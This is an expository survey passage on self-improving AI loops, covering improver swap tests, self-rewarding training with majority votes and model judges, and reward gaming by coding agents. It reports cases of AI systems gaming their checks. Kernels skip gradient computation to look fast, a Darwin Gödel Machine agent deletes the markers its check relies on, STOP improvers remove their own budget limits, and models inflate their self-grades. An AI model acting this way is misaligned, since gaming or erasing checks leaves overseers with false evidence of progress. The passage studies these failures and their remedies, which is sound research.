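Repeating the run does not help if the system's state fully determines its improver, because each state then appears with the same improver in every run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove their result under this condition. Real loops involve chance and may sometimes pair similar states with different improvers, which would provide some of the missing information. But a loop that changes its improver only through the edits it keeps comes close to meeting the condition.

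### What a frozen improver can show

The usual control experiment runs the loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver throughout. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better than its frozen version, whose gains tapered off quickly. In the hyperagent experiments, the full system had median scores of 0.710 on paper review and 0.372 on robotics, compared with 0.0 and 0.213 for the version with a frozen meta agent.

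Comparing a run whose improver can change with one whose improver is frozen tests whether allowing changes gives a better result over the whole run. This helps in choosing a loop, and a better result is evidence that the changes to the improver mattered at some point. The comparison does not show that the later improver is better than the original when both start from the same state, because the two runs soon reach different systems. For example, an early change to the improver might lead one run to state B while the frozen run stays at A. The first run would then gain 0.8 in the next round and the frozen run 0.1, even if the original improver would also have gained 0.8 from B.

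### Swapping the improver

To test the missing combinations, researchers run a swap test, in which they give both improvers identical copies of one system. They then measure the resulting systems on tasks that were not used during the improvement process. Matching the budgets takes care, since two improvers that make the same number of proposals may use very different amounts of computation.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran an early test of this kind. Their improver is a short program that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a piece of code, it can be its own input:

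Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In each round, the current improver searches for a version of itself whose solutions score higher on average across a set of tasks. The language model never changes. GPT-4 proposed established search methods, including genetic algorithms, which combine and vary the best solutions. An early design put the budget limits in the improver's own prompt, but later versions of the improver deleted them, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

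The main task was to predict labels for strings of ten bits. Each label depended on whether certain hidden positions contained an odd number of ones, and some of the example labels were wrong. Each version of the improver started from the same simple solution, and the researchers scored the results on 50 new instances. With GPT-4, average performance over five runs rose during the first rounds of self-improvement, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral it fell. A model that makes its improver worse has to use that worse version for its next attempt.

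Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better GPT-4 improvers, the product of four rounds, and compared it with the original on five other tasks:

| Task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| String grid distance, a programming-contest problem | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT, satisfying a set of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
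| Maxcut, dividing a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit-string task without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improver had never worked on these tasks, so its advantage was not limited to the first task. However, the researchers had picked a good improver, so the figures do not describe a typical run. The comparison also measures how well an improver improves solutions to tasks, which may be a different skill from improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues give this possible difference as one reason why performance did not rise steadily in individual runs.

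Chen, Zhu and Zheng identify two smaller comparisons in which the later improver also did better, given the same starting point and an equal budget. Sivia applied its original and its learned updating procedures to the same skill. MASS used versions of a model from before and after a round of improvement to optimise the same workflows. Model judges reported gains in MASS, but results on two benchmarks that run the code did not improve.

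#### Transferring only the meta agent

The hyperagent researchers tested whether meta agents from the paper-review and robotics runs would help with a new task, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. They measured this with improvement@50, the difference in test score between a starting task agent and the best agent that a fixed meta agent produces from it in 50 iterations.

The first comparison in *Hyperagents* transferred whole hyperagents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count it as a swap test because the task agent moved along with the meta agent. The November 2026 version of the paper transfers each agent separately. With both original agents, the median improvement over five runs was 0.0. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, and transferring both gave 0.630. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the meta agent.

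The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the starting agent again scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format. The transferred meta agents came from runs with the same formatting problem in paper review, so they may have learned to improve agents in general, to fix this particular fault, or both. A starting agent that already produced valid answers would allow a cleaner test.

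#### Two tests with stronger starting systems

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI-v1, a system that changes its own harness, training data and weights. A scheduler decides which kind of change to make next, and the system can also revise the procedures that propose changes. After each complete cycle, called a term, another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions. None of these agents can change the tests or the rules for accepting a new system. In the main experiments, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B filled every role that required a language model.

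The first term raised the average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the improved system and gave both the same budget for a second term. Averaged over five repetitions, the original improver added 4.9 points to one copy and the updated improver added 7.2 to the other. The updated improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. This is the most direct evidence among these experiments that a loop can produce a better improver for an already working system. However, the updated improver had just spent a term on the same four benchmarks, so its advantage may come partly from knowledge of them.

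AIDE² gave a less clear result. Srikanth and colleagues took the research agent accepted at step 47 of the main run, used it as the outer-loop agent, and compared it with the hand-built agent that had produced it. Each tried to improve a copy of the step-47 agent in three 50-step runs. The average final grade was 0.780 with the newer outer-loop agent and 0.782 with the hand-built one.

The newer improver reached its final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for its rival, but three runs of each were too few to establish that it was faster. Srikanth and colleagues called the test inconclusive. Results varied between runs because the outer loop tried different rewrites and the research agents it graded varied in performance. More runs, with a full outside evaluation of each final agent, would have cost too much. The two improvers may still differ by an amount too small for this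 test to detect.

### Does the advantage grow?

A single successful swap test shows that one improver is better than another. The idea of an intelligence explosion also requires each better improver to help produce a still better one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng would accept a claim of this compounding only if repeated swap tests showed the improver's advantage growing and the total cost was reported.

The hyperagent experiments do not show that agents that rewrite their own programs become better at improving themselves. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 iterations on mathematics grading, runs that started with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The large advantage at 50 iterations may therefore have been mainly a head start. In *Verification and Self-Improvement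 in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) formally distinguishes finding solutions faster from being able to solve more problems.

Tan and colleagues continued MetaRSI-v1 for five terms, with and without updates to the improver. The total gain was 26.2 points with updates and 20.7 without. Between the second term and the fifth, the gain per term fell from 7.2 points to 1.4 with updates, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without. The two improvers worked on the same system only in the second term. From the third term on, their systems differed, so the difference in gains could have shrunk because the improvers were weaker, because the systems had less left to improve, or both.

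## What happens when a model's own judgments are the reward?

The agents in the previous section rewrote themselves, but their scores came from outside benchmarks. Many tasks have no such benchmark, so the reward may have to come from the model itself. It can be based on a vote among the model's answers, which R-Zero used to label its questions, or on the model's grade for each answer, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

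### Rewarding the most common answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) and *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) train models on mathematics questions without using the known answers. The model answers each question many times. Every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

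Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 and the model answers it ten times. The table shows four possible outcomes:

| Ten sampled answers | Most common | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 four times, 15 three times, three others once each | 12 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 15 four times, 12 three times, three others once each | 15 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 7 |
| 15 twice, 12 once, seven others once each | 15 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 9 |
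| 0 ten times | 0 | None to reward | 10 of 10 |

Training makes the right answer more likely in the first case and a wrong answer more likely in the second. The last case earns the highest total reward, and a model can earn that reward on every question by always answering 0.

The method can still work for a while, because the right answer is often the most common one even when most attempts are wrong. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the questions of four benchmarks, and its average score on those questions rose from 31.1 to 54.9 percent. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. The votes also improved during training. On one benchmark, a smaller model ended more than 20 points above what a vote among its original answers would have scored. The experiments with random rewards showed that results from Qwen models need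 caution, but Llama-3.1-8B also gained, from 26.8 to 35.0 percent on average.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the success on AIME partly to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start, the majority answer was right for only 37 percent of the questions, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were right. The third row of the table shows how a wrong label can still produce correct rewards, since seven of the ten answers are wrong in other ways and correctly earn 0.

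The 92 percent makes the reward look better than it is, because when the label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. In the third row, GRPO would give each copy of 15 an advantage of +2.0 and every other answer, including the right one, −0.5, so training would still push the model toward 15.

### From agreement to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested their models on competition problems outside the training data. At its best, the self-trained model roughly doubled its starting score, and on two of three training sets it matched a model trained on the true answers. The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems. On it, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while the reward suddenly jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

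*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) measured a similar collapse in a small Qwen model. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every question, which was correct for about 2.4 percent of them.

A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives 0 as its final answer. It does the same after solving a problem about a spinning wheel. Both answers earn the full reward because all the model's attempts agree on 0.

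The collapse spreads because an update on one question also changes the model's answers to others. The model stops learning from a single question once all its answers to it agree. With thousands of questions, there is always more disagreement to remove, and the model can remove it all by giving the same stock answer to every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to this link between questions. It cites an experiment in which training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently ended in reward gaming. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on only 30 problems.

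Wrong labels drive the decline in performance. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) removed the wrong majority labels from training, and the model's performance stayed stable. Identifying those labels required the true answers, which aren't available when a model's own judgments are the reward.

Taking more samples does not correct a majority label when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this error bias and distinguishes it from chance, where ten samples, for example, may happen to favour an answer that the model does not usually give. A thousand samples would nearly eliminate chance errors but would return the biased answer even more consistently. Wang and colleagues conclude that this bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

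In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several other rewards based on the model's own confidence and found that accuracy also rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended mainly on the starting model, particularly on whether it was confident when it was right. They attribute the pattern to sharpening, in which training strengthens the model's initial preferences. This helps where those preferences are correct and does harm where they are not.

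### Delaying the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Early stopping: they held back 1 percent of the DAPO questions, with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those questions peaked. The model kept nearly all of its best performance on other tests.
- Fixed labels: the original model voted on every question before training began, and the labels never changed. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy.
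- Easier questions: training on the easiest third of the set avoided the collapse for three passes through the data.

Early stopping works because a few known correct answers from outside the loop show when the reward no longer tracks accuracy. Keeping the labels fixed prevents drift, but it also prevents them from improving as the model does.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, looked for labels that could improve without following the model too closely. In their first method, another model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. In the second, a slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, votes on the labels. After each training step, the teacher's weights change as follows:

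new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

The student is the model in training. The constant α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run, so at each step the teacher moves 1 percent of the way toward the student at first and 0.01 percent by the end.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, in percent, after training on about 14,000 DAPO questions. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and the other two tests are harder.

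| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2 | 71.2 | 4.6 |
| Majority vote | 64.1 | 73.4 | 9.2 |
| Vote on rephrased question | 75.9 | 73.8 | 10.6 |
| Slow teacher's vote | 91.9 | 77.8 | 14.3 |
| True answers | 85.1 | 83.6 | 20.6 |

The slow teacher stayed stable in all the reported runs, but the rephrasing method still collapsed on DAPO. On the two harder tests, true answers still worked clearly better than any vote.

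Neither method changes which behaviour earns the most reward. A model that answers 0 to both versions of a question still gets the full reward, and so does a student whose teacher has learned to answer 0. The methods make that outcome harder to reach. *Don't Peek at the Answer* instead uses the reward to reinforce the reasoning but not the text of the final answer. In its experiment, accuracy stayed close to that of training on true answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check the votes, so a popular wrong answer can lose.

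### More convincing wrong answers

A vote measures only agreement, whereas a judge that reads an answer could in principle find the mistake in it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered problems from GSM8K four times each, then graded its answers without seeing the known answers, which Zhou used only for the audit. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

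After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8 percent of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6 percent. Accuracy barely changed, from 20.9 to 20.2 percent.

The gap between the two figures depends on three quantities. Let a be the model's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and M its false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − M of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones, so

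pass rate = a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F

Subtracting the accuracy a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)F − aM

Before training, accuracy (a) was 0.209. The judge accepted a fraction F = 0.651 of wrong answers and rejected a fraction M = 0.036 of correct ones. The formula (1 − a)F − aM gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the gap between the judge's pass rate and the accuracy. After training, F was 0.906 in one run, while a and M had hardly changed. The gap for that run was about 0.72, close to the three-run average of 0.735. Almost all of the increase came from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

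Since F cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. A judge can overstate a model's accuracy by up to 80 percentage points if the model is right 20 percent of the time, but by at most 10 if it is right 90 percent of the time.

Two controls help to identify the cause. First, Zhou had the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, the share it accepted rose from 65 to 89 percent, so the answers had changed, not only the judge. The wrong answers it accepted after training were neatly laid out but had faulty arithmetic. They were also shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so a preference for length does not explain the result. Second, Zhou repeated the training with rewards based on the known answers. The gap then changed by less than one point and accuracy rose by about three, which points to the judge's reward, not DPO,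 as the cause.

The main result comes from an artificial setting. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and had it return a final answer and a short trace. This held accuracy near 20 percent on problems the model solves 93 percent of the time when it can reason. With step-by-step reasoning allowed, accuracy was between 76 and 88 percent, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the model was right 89 percent of the time and the judge slightly understated its accuracy. When Zhou repeated the suppressed-reasoning experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

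Low accuracy also occurs without suppression, on tasks that are hard for the model. Zhou let Qwen3-1.7B reason freely about recent programming problems and write 16 programs for each. For a single program, the pass rate given by the model's own judge exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. When Zhou selected the program the judge rated best, the gap grew to 59 points. The selected programs passed the hidden tests only 29 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a single program. The experiment involved no training, so selecting what a judge prefers can be enough to widen the gap.

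### Why more judges may not help

A natural response is to bring in judges from other developers. Zhou gave the wrong answers to several judges that had played no part in the training. The table shows the percentage that each accepted in one run:

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
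| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The panel in the last row accepts an answer only if every member does, yet it accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. The average over three runs was 65 percent. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted after training, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted before.

Panels work well when their members make unrelated mistakes. If each of three judges accepts half of all wrong answers, independently of the others, all three accept only 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. Now suppose that half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Each judge still accepts half of all wrong answers, but the panel accepts

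½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5 percent

If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the panel accepts 0.9³, or 73 percent, of them. Zhou proves more generally that when judges respond to the same signs of plausibility, no voting rule can reliably reject answers that every judge finds plausible, provided that an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer.

Using the panel as the reward made the problem worse. The model learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

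Judges share mistakes even when nobody has trained a model to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with this formula:

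effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel agreed with the human majority on 72.0 percent of the items. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The best single judge reached 71.8 percent and beat the panel on two other sets of questions. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the actual panel and the independent one, even when Kohli gave them the right answers.

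### When the auditor shares the bias

Shared mistakes also weaken audits, even on held-out tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this with a number λ, which measures how strongly the auditor shares the development judge's bias. It is 0 if the auditor's errors are unrelated to that bias and 1 if the auditor is the same judge used in the same way. On average,

audited gain − true gain = λ × increase in the judge's bias

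Zhou's error rates suggest how large this effect can be. In the run shown in the table above, the pass rate given by the model's own judge rose by about 20 points while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. The same figures imply that Gemma's pass rate rose by about 12 points and Llama's by about 5. An audit by Gemma would have reported a 12-point gain for a model that had not improved, or a λ of about 0.6. For Llama, λ would be about 0.25. An auditor from another company may reduce the error, but measuring the reduction requires a reference that does not share the bias, such as known answers.

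### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found a much more effective remedy: requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate was 0.012, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout. When the judge was instead told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, the rate was 0.719. Both figures come from 128 test problems. A judge that solved the problem without seeing the model's answer did about equally well on the full test set, and it still accepted 97 percent of the right answers.

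The reason is that an independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate can therefore be no higher than its own error rate:

F ≤ 1 − (share of these problems that the judge solves)

Qwen3-4B solved about 93 percent of the problems, so an independent judge should accept at most 7 percent of wrong answers. The judge told to recompute accepted 72 percent, so it cannot have been solving the problems independently. Zhou concludes that the displayed answer influenced it.

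In the experiments with Gemma, the blind judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words), while the ordinary judge had only 256. Part of the blind judge's advantage there may therefore come from extra computation rather than independence.

Zhou also used the blind judge's verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented a false gain, but accuracy stayed about the same.

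The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problem. In the main experiment, the judge had a large advantage because it could reason, while Zhou had prevented the model it was checking from doing so. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-weight judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-weight judge, most of whose own solutions were wrong. A loop working at the limit of its ability is more likely to resemble the second case. If the judge trained along with the model, the setup would be close to majority voting, and answering 0 to everything would again earn full marks.

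The remedy also works only for tasks with a single answer to compare. Two good summaries of an article will rarely match word for word, so a mismatch does not show that either is bad. Zhou suggests that a judge might instead commit in advance to a marking scheme or a set of tests, but leaves this to future work.

### Models that set their own grades

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies what happens when a model directly controls its reward by grading itself. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions. In the first, an outside score was the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, its own grade was the reward.

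In the third condition, the model can always give itself a grade of 1, whatever it writes. If honest grading would earn an average of r per task, always giving itself a 1 earns 1 − r more. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* did not create this incentive as directly, because its training reinforced the responses rather than the act of giving a high grade.

When Llama's own grade was the reward for summarising news articles, that grade rose to about 0.95, while the outside score was about 0.05. The outside score was about 0.20 when it was the reward instead. It measures overlap with a reference summary, so a low score does not by itself prove that a summary is bad, and the comparison between conditions is more informative. The models' grades exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 when those grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Separating the grade from the reward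 therefore removed the extra inflation, but the models remained considerably overconfident.

The inflation was smaller on tasks with clearer right answers. It was about 0.20 when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its own grades but still got 75 percent of the answers right.

### Where self-judging matched a formal checker

Self-judging can work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, both 7 × 3 − 2 and 2 × 7 + 5 are correct. A judge can check either with two steps of arithmetic. If it accepted only answers that matched its own solution, it would reject a correct one.

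Simonds and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model as the judge and showed it only the final answer, so a persuasive explanation could not sway it. They tried four sets of instructions for the judge. All four worked early in training, but the model being trained later learned to exploit three of them, and its true performance suffered. With the fourth and most explicit set, the model improved by about 20 percent, as did a model trained with a formal checker.

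That success still depended on outside information. Simonds and colleagues revised the instructions to reduce false positives, which led to the fourth version, and used the formal checker to see which versions resisted exploitation. The judge's reward alone would not have shown this, since it stayed high when the model was exploiting the instructions.

They also found that a model can improve even when its judge is imperfect. On simple integration problems, the judge accepted about 10 percent of wrong answers and rejected about 10 percent of right ones, and the model still improved. In another experiment, GPT-4o judged a model stronger than itself on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a university calculus competition. GPT-4o scored 42 percent, while the model it judged rose from 50 to 67 percent. GPT-4o was also harder to exploit than the smaller Qwen judge. In Zhou's experiments, by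 comparison, a 14-billion-weight judge still accepted 77 percent of the wrong answers after self-play. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether, as models become more capable, their ability to exploit judges will grow faster than judges' ability to detect it.

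## Do tests and running the code prevent gaming?

Loops that write code often use executable checks because, unlike a model judge, these checks can't be influenced by a persuasive explanation. An executable check runs the program and compares its output with the expected output, or measures its speed. It covers only the inputs it runs and the quantities it measures, so a loop may still find programs that do well only on those.

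### Faster in the test, no faster in use

The most direct evidence on how often this happens comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) later included in full in *SpecBench*. The researchers gave agents a public evaluation to improve against and kept a more realistic one private. They counted a run as gaming if it raised the public score but not the private one.

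One set of tasks came from KernelBench, where the goal is to write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics chip. On 43 of these tasks, the public score was the kernel's speed when it ran alone. For the private score, the researchers used the kernel to train a complete model and measured how fast the training ran. The other ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems. Their public score covered only some of the test cases, and their private score covered all of them.

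Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each made three attempts at every task, with 100 steps of editing and testing per attempt. Across all the experiments, 73.8 percent of KernelBench runs and 46.8 percent of ALE-Bench runs improved the public score but not the private one. In the standard setting, the KernelBench rate among the three models ranged from 70.5 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

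Longer runs made the problem worse. On KernelBench, the rate rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The paper also describes these figures as the share of tasks with a public gain minus the share with a private gain, which is a slightly different quantity, so they are not directly comparable with the 73.8 percent. The researchers suggest that most of the real improvements come in early steps, so the changes selected in later steps are increasingly exploits.

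Their examples of exploits include a kernel that skips calculating gradients, the quantities training uses to adjust a model's weights. It runs faster but is useless for training. Another kernel works only for the input sizes in the test.

The definition also counts some honest work as gaming. If an operation takes up 2 percent of training time, doubling its speed makes the whole run about 1 percent faster, and noise in the timing could hide that. The 73.8 percent therefore measures how often a gain on the test failed to become a gain in use, not how often an agent cheated.

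### Asking agents to review their own work

The researchers also tested whether agents could catch themselves gaming. In a review, the agent looked at the history of its edits and scores and judged whether the search was exploiting quirks of the benchmark. If it found signs of this, later prompts included a warning. Reviews took place at random after a set share of steps, or whenever the public score reached a new best. The table shows the percentage of runs that counted as gaming, averaged over the three models:

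| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10 percent of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15 percent of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20 percent of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing 15 percent of steps reduced gaming on KernelBench, but reviewing 10 or 20 percent did not. Nothing in the method explains why 15 percent would work better, so chance may account for some of the difference. Reviewing each new best score lowered the gaming rate by 19 percentage points on KernelBench but raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench figures are imprecise because each comes from ten tasks and at most 90 runs.

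Self-review may have had little effect because it did not change the score. The search still favoured the code with the best public result, whatever the agent had concluded about how the code achieved it.

### Passing tests for 123 rounds

Tests in a simulated physical world have the same weakness, because someone still has to define success. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had coding agents improve the software of a simulated household robot. The main task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from a kitchen counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. The agents studied the robot's failures, rewrote its skills and installed new vision and planning models. Each rewritten skill had to pass tests that included replays of the recorded failure and, in most cases, comparisons with the old version on new scenes.

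The loop accepted dozens of changes. After 123 rounds and several weeks of continuous operation, the robot had not completed the fridge task once.

One cause was a test with the wrong boundary. The evaluator used a sphere around the base of the robot's arm to decide whether the robot had driven close enough to reach an object. The agent learned to park the robot at the sphere's edge, where the arm could not grasp the object. Hundreds of recorded successes were within a millimetre of that edge. Wang does not consider this reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agent did what it was told. It still fits the broader definition of reward gaming, which does not require intent.

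The robot had other problems besides the sphere. In the last twenty rounds, it failed to find the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes and failed to grasp the object in the fourth. Its vision models could find shelves but not identify the top one. The agent tried to compensate with geometric rules, which grew to about three thousand lines of code but did not solve the problem.

The acceptance tests were also too weak. If the old skill already succeeded on all the new scenes, the tests required no improvement. About two dozen changes therefore passed by fixing recorded failures the agent had already seen. When Wang reran comparisons in which the old and new versions had produced different results, nearly half of the differences did not recur.

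Even a sound test of one skill reveals little about a long task. In slightly simplified form, Wang's formula for the effect of improving a single step is

gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × improvement in the step × chance of finishing afterwards

Suppose the robot reaches the grasping step in 5 percent of attempts and completes the task after 10 percent of successful grasps. Improving its grasping by 20 percentage points raises task success by 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. Something like this happened in the experiment. In round 118, the loop found a better way of grasping, which won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the next five rounds brought no successes on any task.

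A loop that scores only the final outcome can reinforce accidental successes. The robot sometimes succeeded at an easier task, putting an object in the sink, but usually because it opened its gripper in the wrong place and the object happened to fall in.

The agents could not edit the tests, so people had to keep correcting them. People made 113 repairs to the tests, instructions and memory around the agents, about two for every skill change the loop accepted.

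### Removing the evidence

An agent that can edit its own program may be able to change the evidence that a test relies on. This happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues wanted the system to correct a fault in which an agent wrote fake output for a tool it had never used. To detect this, they inserted markers into the record whenever an agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool.

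One agent made real progress by improving its records of tool use and then deleting tool output from its text when it found that no tool had run. Another agent scored highly without solving the problem of invented tool use, because it removed the markers that the check used to detect it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that such gaming was more frequent when they did not hide the scoring functions from the agents. Hiding a scoring function protects only partly if the agent controls the records that the function reads, because any edit that removes the markers will raise the score, even if the agent knows nothing about how the check works.

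### A collapse that is not gaming

Gaming raises a score without the improvement the score should represent. A training loop can also fail by losing both the score and the ability. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models on programming problems with a grader that ran each program and passed or failed it. Lin used REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning that, unlike GRPO, does not compare each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

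In one 200-step run, the share of problems that a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights solved at the first attempt rose from 25 percent to 81 percent after 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. This failure was visible in the loop's own measurements because the score fell, whereas a trick that fooled Lin's grader would have kept the score high. In the majority-vote experiments, the reward rose as accuracy collapsed.

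Lin proposes that early training strengthens useful habits the model already has, while further training narrows its answers around brittle patterns that once earned rewards. The experiments tracked accuracy but not the variety of the model's answers, so they do not test this explanation directly. A penalty for drifting from a reference model did not prevent the collapse. With a constant penalty, accuracy was 10 percent or less at the end of each of three consecutive 50-step periods.

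For the main comparison, Lin trained models in chains of ten 20-step periods, called campaigns, and tried three remedies:

- Memory between campaigns: a system called CARE compares each campaign's final accuracy with its peak. It then decides whether to repeat the training recipe, shorten the next campaign or reject the recipe.
- Early stopping: each campaign starts from the best model of the one before. Its length is the number of steps the previous campaign took to reach its peak, plus three, within fixed limits.
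- A different training method: GRPO replaces REINFORCE.

The table shows how accurate the seven-billion-weight model was, in percent, at the end of the chain. Each run used a different random seed.

| Training method | Added control | Average final accuracy | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | 11.8 | 5.2 to 18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE | CARE | 13.8 | 2.8 to 27.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE | Early stopping | 22.2 | 14.1 to 28.0 | 3 |
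| GRPO | None | 20.7 | 15.7 to 25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO | CARE | 20.4 | 10.9 to 28.6 | 5 |
| GRPO | Early stopping | 17.0 | 0.0 to 28.1 | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO had the highest averages when used separately, but both intervals overlap with that of plain REINFORCE. With a smaller model of three billion weights, CARE did best at 9.5 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for early stopping, 6.8 percent for GRPO and 4.9 percent for plain REINFORCE. When Lin matched the five runs by seed, the 95 percent interval for the difference between CARE and plain REINFORCE was 0.4 to 8.9 points.

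Which method scored higher also depended on the test. After five campaigns, the larger model scored 12.3 percent with plain REINFORCE and 20.0 percent with CARE. On another set of Python problems, it scored 41.5 percent with plain REINFORCE and 26.8 percent with CARE.

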